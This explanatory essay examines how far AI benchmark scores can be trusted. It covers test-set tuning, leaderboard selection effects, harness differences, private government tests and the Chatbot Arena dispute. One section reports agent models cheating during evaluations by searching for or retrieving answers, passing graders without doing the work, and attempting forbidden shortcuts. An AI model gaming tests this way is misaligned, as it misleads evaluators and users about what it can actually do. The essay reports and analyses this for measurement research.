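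Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The drop could have come from chance in drawing the new images, years of tuning on the old ones, or a difference in difficulty. Chance accounts for about 1 point at most on a set of 10,000 images. If tuning were responsible, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, each point gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed.

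Difficulty fits better. By choosing only the easiest of their candidate images, the researchers could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

The argument about newer models depends partly on how the loss is measured. In relative terms, the newer model lost more. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of a method from before convolutional networks less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. But the ranking of the models is stable on either measure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the progress came from tuning on the test.

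### Why tuning on the test often does little harm

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a model's test score rises when the test is used to choose its settings. They ran 1,200 trials on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each trial, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, for a total of 36,000 models. They picked one winner by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test, then compared the two winners' test scores.

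Choosing a model by its test score gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, but usually a small one. On CIFAR-10, the model chosen this way and the one chosen without using the test had the same test score in 48% of trials, almost always because they were the same model. For 20 of 24 combinations of model design and benchmark, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated trials. The ranking of designs stayed essentially the same when the researchers tuned all of them on the test.

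That last condition matters because random variation averages out over many comparisons, while tuning on the test set always favours the team that does it. The language models in the study were also tiny by current standards, with at most 142 million parameters.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), suggests that the effect is small because a successful recipe contains very little information about the test. In their experiments, an AI agent developed models by trying ideas and checking validation scores. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the winning recipe, at most 32 or 64 tokens long, which is too short to hold the answers to thousands of questions. The second agent largely matched the first agent's results without access to the validation data or the first agent's code. In one case, 16 tokens naming the model's size,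 optimiser and a few other choices were enough to reproduce a small language model.

Agents that were told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This advantage disappeared when a second agent worked from a short summary.

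With yes-or-no feedback, the error also has a provable limit. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the final score is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. For a benchmark with 500 questions, the same formula gives a limit of about 15 points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the proof can't rule out a large one on a benchmark of that size.

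### Many benchmarks at once

Developers of language models usually work towards several scores at once. One new version may be the best yet at programming, another at mathematics, and a third on the average. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection, which relies on only a new record revealing anything about the test. With ten scores that people can weight as they like, many more versions are the best by some weighting, and each reveals something.

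They calculated how many test questions a benchmark needs to remain reliable in the worst case after k submissions. If the number of criteria is fixed, the requirement grows with log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the requirement grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

The researchers tested whether this matters on real benchmarks by attacking four of them, including LiveBench and two versions of HELM, using stored answers. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question at random to one of two existing models. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in the attack on the competition leaderboard.

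When the leaderboard showed results for each task, the final router ranked first on the reused questions in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the benchmark. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the average, the router did so in 0.8% to 76% of trials. It never ranked first on the held-out questions.

Developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But the results mean we can't simply assume that the good experience with ImageNet carries over. Language model benchmarks also tend to have far fewer questions than ImageNet. On the other hand, successive checkpoints are closely related, which reduces the selection effect. This kind of luck seems more likely to explain a lead of 1 or 2 points between similar models than a rise of 20 points over a year.

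### Benchmarks that developers don't look at

A developer can check for the problem by keeping some benchmarks out of its decisions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes using one set of benchmarks during development and running another only on finished models. The team designed the prompts for the unseen set separately, so that they would not reflect choices made for the development set.

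Afterwards, the team ran the unseen tests on earlier stages of the model. The table shows how much the score changed from the end of supervised tuning to the final model.

| Development test → unseen test | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU → GPQA | +2.3 → +3.8 | +4.2 → +4.7 |
| Reasoning: BBH → AGIEval | −1.9 → +3.1 | −0.7 → +1.8 |
| Mathematics: MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 → +3.1 | +9.3 → +0.1 |
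| Programming: HumanEval → BigCodeBench | −2.3 → −4.1 | −0.5 → +9.4 |
| Instructions: IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +9.6 → +6.7 | +1.1 → +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 → +2.5 | +2.6 → +3.4 |

On average, the improvement carried over to the unseen tests. Mathematics was the exception, as most of the gain on MATH did not appear on the unseen test. The team attributes this partly to formatting. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learned to use it everywhere, which interfered with their reasoning on the unseen test and caused grading errors. The programming results are uncertain because the unseen test had only 148 tasks.

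The clearest case of a choice that helped only on the development test was in instruction following. IFEval checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of precise constraint, and the team wrote IFEval-OOD with 52 new ones, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Leaving one set of synthetic data out of the supervised tuning lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but barely changed the IFEval-OOD score (17.6 with the data and 18.0 without). Someone who looked only at IFEval would have thought the data was essential for following instructions.

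These comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection, because the team had also trained on data aimed at the development benchmarks. Training, selection, or both may explain the missing gains in mathematics and instruction following. A held-out suite can reveal overfitting from either source but can't show which one caused it.

For the Olmo 3 base models, the four held-out benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BBH and LBPP, a programming test. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter model with its predecessor gives an idea of how far the progress carried:

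| Skill | Development average, OLMo 2 → Olmo 3 | Held-out test, OLMo 2 → Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.7 → 54.7 | 16.2 → 23.7 (DeepMind Mathematics) |
| Programming | 10.4 → 30.7 | 3.1 → 17.1 (LBPP) |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.6 → 66.4 | 33.1 → 37.3 (MMLU-Pro) |

The held-out scores rose in all three areas, and BBH rose from 49.6 to 63.5. Picking versions that scored well by luck on the development suite can't produce gains like these on tests the team hadn't run. The smaller rise in mathematics doesn't measure overfitting, though, because the tests differ in difficulty.

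Whether a benchmark is held out depends on how a particular team uses it. Ai2 held BBH out for Olmo 3 a year after using it to develop Tülu 3, and other companies may use any of the four benchmarks to make their own decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* therefore asks all developers to state which benchmarks they monitored and which they kept unseen. As Lambert noted, the large laboratories don't disclose this.

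### The same model in another harness

A score can also change a great deal without any change to the model. The Tülu 3 team tried two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics. One showed solved examples in the style used for base models, and the other asked the model to reason and described the expected answer format.

| Model | Solved examples | Instructions to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (on Llama 3.1 8B) | 21.7 | 13.6 |
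| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.0 | 45.9 |

The Tülu 2 model ranked first of these four with the first prompt and last with the second. Grading also matters, since accepting three ways of marking the final answer on MATH instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. *Tulu 3* reports HumanEval as "pass@10", which counts a problem as solved if any of ten answers works. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will earn an average of 0.2 of a point with one attempt and 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89 with ten, and both are valid scores for different uses of the model.

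For agents, the harness also determines what the model retains during a long task. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that companies published with their new models in September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 is ahead in both tables, but each model's score differs between the tables by more than three times the gap between the two models in either table. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's.

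Marie doesn't object to companies quoting each other's published scores when the conditions match. But a company may tune the harness for its own new model and use older or less favourable results for its competitors. Harness tuning is also selection on the benchmark, so the formula for the best of 20 candidates also applies to the best of 20 prompts. Customers may still get part of the gain if the company ships the same harness with the model.

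### Answers obtained during the test

Agents with tools sometimes search for the answers instead of solving the task, or pass the grader without doing the work. Unlike training data contamination, this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, for runs in which a model had succeeded this way. The share was at least 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 0.3% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. A share of 0.3% adds at most 0.3 points to the score, much less than the standard error on 500 problems. Attempts were far more common than successes, according to CAISI. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*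 reports that all five frontier models in the UK government's security tests tried forbidden shortcuts.

Some benchmarks are much more exposed. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks with the help of an AI judge. The share of runs with a misleading score ranged from zero in five of the sets of runs they examined to 67% on Frontier Science, where agents often retrieved the solution from the paper behind the question. The 67% covers only successful runs (331 of 494), and the share falls to about a third when all 960 runs are counted.

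Shao and colleagues estimate that removing access to the answers lowers the Frontier Science score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the difference between the score for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the score for the other runs (0.403). Some of the gap could therefore reflect other differences between the runs. For instance, more persistent agents might have both found the paper and reasoned better.

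Shao and colleagues' figure for SWE-bench Verified is 21.7%, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. They had picked those 106 runs because the runs already looked suspicious, while CAISI counted all its runs and used older models. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical score is inflated.

Internet access is one of the settings that affect scores. CAISI's *Background* cites a test by the company Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. A developer who tries several harnesses and keeps the highest-scoring one may therefore unintentionally pick the one that makes the answers easiest to find.

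Testers can prevent much of this by restricting access, stating the rules in the prompt and reading the logs. But they also have to agree on test conditions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, and CAISI learned of the difference from the others' published logs. It now runs its coding tests offline.

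## Do higher scores go with better results on tasks that could not be trained for?

A model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models that took both tests, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If five models rank the same on both tests except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The median ρ for Epoch AI's pairs was 0.73.

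It made little difference whether two benchmarks covered the same subject. The medians for same-subject and different-subject pairs were 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch AI's description is inconsistent about which is which.

For normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.73 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues found a similar τ, 0.52, among 61 small open models before they equalised the models' preparation, so this level of agreement between benchmarks isn't peculiar to one collection of scores. In both cases, two benchmarks ranked roughly three-quarters of model pairs in the same order.

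As in Zhang and colleagues' study, some of the agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would rank in the same order. Epoch AI expects less agreement on benchmarks such as Fiction.liveBench that cover only models released since December 2024. It also accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are imprecise. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month should expect less agreement between benchmarks than 0.73 suggests.

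### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine the pattern. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a point, with one score on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the length of the cloud, which captures more of the variation between models than any other direction. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation. With 30 benchmarks, the cloud has 30 dimensions, and each later component captures as much as possible of the variation the earlier ones missed.

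In Epoch AI's data, the first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath among the 12 most heavily weighted benchmarks. A model's score on this component is therefore close to an average of its benchmark scores, which is why Epoch AI calls the component general capability.

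Half is less than the rank correlations might suggest. If k benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For 17 benchmarks with r = 0.73, the share is 75%. A share of one half implies an average correlation of about 0.5. The correlation is probably lower here because this analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, which leaves out many of the easy comparisons between old and new models. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

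The large first component could reflect a single ability behind all the scores ("deep" general capability), or it could reflect developers training each ability separately because customers want them all ("contingent" general capability).

Correlations can't show which of the two accounts is right. Suppose that mathematics, coding and legal reasoning have nothing in common, and that three developers spend 10, 20 and 30 million dollars respectively on each subject. The biggest spender comes first in all three subjects and the smallest comes last. Every correlation is 1, and a single component captures all the variance, just as it would if one general ability determined the scores. The accounts make different predictions only about a developer who spends on mathematics alone. The closest experiments, which used RL on one subject or in one environment, found some gains on other tasks, but far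 smaller than those on the trained task.

Epoch AI's second component slightly supports the contingent account. It has positive weights for tests of agents that use computers or do office work, and negative weights for tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models highest on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only slightly larger than expected in random data, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

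In August 2026, researchers fitted benchmark scores with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. However, the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced consistent axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release probably improves on the last one in its family. The data also included groups of people, who tend to do very well on abstract puzzles and badly on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. That contrast would require more than one axis even if all models had the same strengths and weaknesses. Scores on all four axes can also rise together because developers spend on all of them, as can scores in three subjects.

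The results of equal preparation suggest that both accounts are partly right. Model rankings were more similar across benchmarks once Zhang and colleagues had given every model the same practice, so the models had more in common than their ordinary scores showed, as the deep account predicts. But the models still needed practice on each benchmark to reveal this, even if only a little.

Epoch AI thinks a better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. If scores on it rose with general capability even though no developer had targeted it, that would favour the deep account. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them. Any collection of such benchmarks would also be biased, because benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention than those on which they succeed.

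### Remade benchmarks

The simplest way to avoid memorised questions is to write new ones. In 2024, Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped very little.

A drop like this is only meaningful if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which was the problem with the new ImageNet photographs. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tried to rule out a difference in difficulty. They rewrote one section of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, without any help from language models. They accepted the new version, which they call a retro-holdout, only after four checks had failed to distinguish it from the original:

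- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release, which could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both versions.
- A small language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, where guessing gives 33%.
- The new questions resembled one another in meaning about as much as the originals did.

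They then tested 20 newer models on both versions. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. The excess was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. This excess is a direct measurement of b in ΔS = g + b.

The check on difficulty is the weakest part of the study. The margin of error was about 3 points for one of the old models and 7 to 8 for the other two, so the check could have missed a difference of a few points. Old models are also weak, and questions that are equally hard for them may not be equally hard for GPT-4. A mismatch in difficulty probably can't explain a difference of 16 points, but it might explain one of 5 points.

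Retro-holdouts also become unreliable once models can train on their questions. Parts of the new questions went online in January 2024, so Haimes and colleagues only claim that the comparison is valid for models trained on data from before then.

GSM1k and the retro-holdout cover the shortest of the four distances, which is unseen questions from the same benchmark. A model that passes hasn't just memorised the questions, but it may still have practised thousands of similar ones. For example, training on rewritten MuSR mysteries raised scores as much on mysteries with no rewrites in the training data as on those with them. Newer remakes such as Factory-GSM and MaxxBench go further by changing the setting or the requirements. The more a remake changes, the closer it comes to being a related benchmark, and the harder it is to tell whether a model lost points because the questions were unfamiliar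 or because they were more difficult.

### Government tests with unpublished questions

Government evaluators can write their own tests and keep them secret. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had committed to beforehand. One was PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result.

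On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it looked closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI had also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found something similar two months later. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The two evaluations together give results for seven models on a public programming benchmark and an unpublished one:

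| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

The two rankings differ only in two neighbouring pairs that swap places, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.93. For these seven models, a higher score on the public benchmark generally went with a better result on a test that no developer had seen.

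The gaps between models changed much more than their order. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is unpublished. Near the top of a scale, a small gap in percentage points can reflect a large difference in performance, so odds (the ratio of success to failure) are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-bench Verified and about 4.5 times on PortBench.

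OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, has almost the same scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, so the scores don't show that DeepSeek trained for SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI didn't. Outside mathematics, the two models are within about 3 points of each other on every benchmark for which CAISI gives both results. PortBench may separate strong models from weak ones better, particularly since faulty tasks limit how far a strong model can pull ahead on SWE-bench Verified. The tests may also require different skills, since rewriting a whole program is different work from fixing one bug. Opus 4.8's results suggest this too, as it leads GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench.

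PortBench therefore shows the gap between scores on one programming benchmark and another. It doesn't show how much of a change in that gap comes from training aimed at the public test. CAISI's other held-out test used unpublished puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%. Similar puzzles are public, so a developer can practise for that test without seeing its questions.

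*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the benchmark WeirdML, found the same difference between public and private tests using a larger set of benchmarks. It measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on 9 public and 8 private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each one and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed 4.3 months later.

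By 2026, the delay was about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The researchers suspect that open-model developers filter out test data less thoroughly or train more for the tests. They also describe biases that would exaggerate the delay on private benchmarks. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some of these hosts serve slightly degraded versions of the models. On a few of the "private" tests, closed-model companies had some access to the questions. The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects, since all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

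Some unpublished tests show a shorter delay. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model trailed by 4 to 7 months on the institute's own hacking tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that open models are very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others. If open models' scores came mostly from preparing for well-known tests, the models should generally do badly on obscure ones.

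The latest government test of a Kimi model adds little evidence on this question. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on hacking, and their main benchmark, ExploitBench, is public. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than the American companies did, so a weak result here isn't evidence that Kimi's scores in other subjects are inflated.

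Secret tests have drawbacks too. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check whether a private benchmark measures what its owner claims, and that an owner who also sells services to AI companies has a conflict of interest. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the design and the evidence that the test works, as the makers of the American SAT do.

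A test is also harder to keep secret with AI than with students, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question and could store it. CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own machines but used OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services. Any leak of PortBench is therefore more likely to have helped the American models.

### Questions that had no known answer

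Metaculus is a forecasting site where people and bots state probabilities for future outcomes, such as election results and economic figures. Nobody can leak the answers to these questions because they don't exist yet.

Forecasting differs greatly from the tasks in GSM8K or SWE-bench because it covers many subjects and needs recent information, judgement and honest uncertainty. But developers can train models on thousands of old questions with known outcomes and score the forecasts automatically. Forecasting therefore tests transfer to another domain only for models whose developers did not train them to forecast, and outsiders don't know which those are. The bots are also whole systems, with search tools and ways of combining several forecasts, so one bot can beat another without containing a better model.

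Open mathematical problems rule out recall of the answer even more clearly, since there is no existing solution to copy. A new proof is good evidence that a model is useful for mathematics, because proving new theorems is what research mathematicians do. It is much weaker evidence of transfer to other domains. Mathematics suits RL unusually well, because a program can check a final answer or a formal proof, and developers have trained on it heavily. A model could become excellent at mathematics this way without getting any better at reading contracts. A new proof also would not show whether the model succeeded because of practice on competition problems, training on research mathematics, broader pretraining or more computation per problem.

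### Code that maintainers would accept

The best evidence about real use comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written code changes as they would in their normal work. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Nearly all of the AI-written changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

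Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved 68% of these, so METR divided each merge rate by 0.68. If reviewers would accept a model's changes for 34% of the problems, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

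Models with nearly equal automatic scores could also differ considerably in how useful they would be to a maintainer, so the score could fail to show progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems in the sample and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found that the newer model wrote better code, so more of its changes would have been acceptable. GPT-5 passed on 61 but did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

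METR also estimated that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. If so, the benchmark would increasingly overstate progress, but the estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects it had the opposite sign.

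The study only partly reflects real use. The reviewers' standard was realistic, but the problems came from the benchmark itself, and models may remember the original fixes. A remembered fix would be more likely to pass both the tests and the review, so merge rates on new problems could be lower. On the other hand, the models had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have different results.

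## Which gains do developers report, and why?

Companies probably run far more benchmarks than they publish, and each chooses which results to include when it announces a new model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues every benchmark mentioned in the press releases and blog posts for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

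The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A buyer comparing new models from two developers will therefore often find few benchmarks on which both published a score.

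These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem. They count benchmarks rather than mentions, so a test that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. The sample also includes models that produce images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a text model's announcement to include a speech benchmark.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

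Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work as "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. They add that criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report. This is weak evidence that criticism has little effect, because almost half the year remained and the benchmark was new.

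The study's larger limitation is that the researchers saw only what companies published. To show that a company picked flattering results, they would also need the results it left out. A company that sells a coding agent has an honest reason to report coding tests.

Still, a selection of benchmarks can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose models A and B are equally good overall, and A's lead over B averages zero across 40 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If A's developer publishes only the 12 benchmarks where A's lead is largest, the published table will show A ahead by about 5.7 points on average. B's developer can publish a table that favours B by just as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern, since it looked stronger on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report than on CAISI's, though CAISI's tests also covered different skills.

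### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by the organisation LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

LMArena converts the strengths into points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

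*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. The researchers found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants at once under false names and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found none from academic laboratories.

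To estimate the benefit, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. According to the paper's main text, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten. By the formula for the expected best score among several candidates, the standard deviation of the variants' scores would be about 27 points in the first case and about 65 in the second.

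The researchers also tried the method on the real Arena. They entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's organisers disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They mainly objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers picked arbitrarily. They put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model, and said it fades to zero as new votes arrive.

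LMArena is right about the simulation, and the paper's two inconsistent figures illustrate the problem. But LMArena's 11 points cover only luck, which new votes correct. The variants in the simulation also differed in real strength, and a company that finds the variant that voters like best keeps that advantage. LMArena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how closely voters' preferences match customers' needs.

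LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores give no evidence of a difference in quality. That is true, but Singh and colleagues had not claimed a difference. They wanted to show that a developer could enter a model twice and keep whichever score happened to be higher. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one to the other.

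LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows, and that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues write that Cohere learned of private testing only after contacting the organisers in November 2024, and entered its private variants in early 2025 to measure the benefit. LMArena has since promised to state clearly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

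Two other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena objected that the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share at 40.9%. The revised paper attributes 8.9% of the Arena's data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones, a total close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also confirmed that it shows some models more often than others, but said it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. The researchers had recorded models from Google and OpenAI in up to 34% of a day's contests, and models from the start-up Reka in at most 3.3%.

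This exposure supplies training data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request sent to that model. Some requests also recur word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 did in January. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times on the same number of examples, changing only the share that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

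| Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers call this a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on ArenaHard and the Arena correlate at 98.6%. However, a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data.

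Because the amount of training stayed fixed, the experiment is also evidence about whether benchmark-like data competes with other data. The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was highly specific. I think that conclusion is too strong, because conversation data would hardly improve answers to academic multiple-choice questions even if it made the model much better at conversation. Requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better control.

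LMArena's reply refutes the claim of a 100-point advantage but not the main finding. LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants, and it confirmed that it publishes results only for publicly available models. It now plans to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in, but only if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. The score came from an unreleased "experimental" version tuned for conversation. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers. When the released version entered the Arena, it ranked around 32nd.

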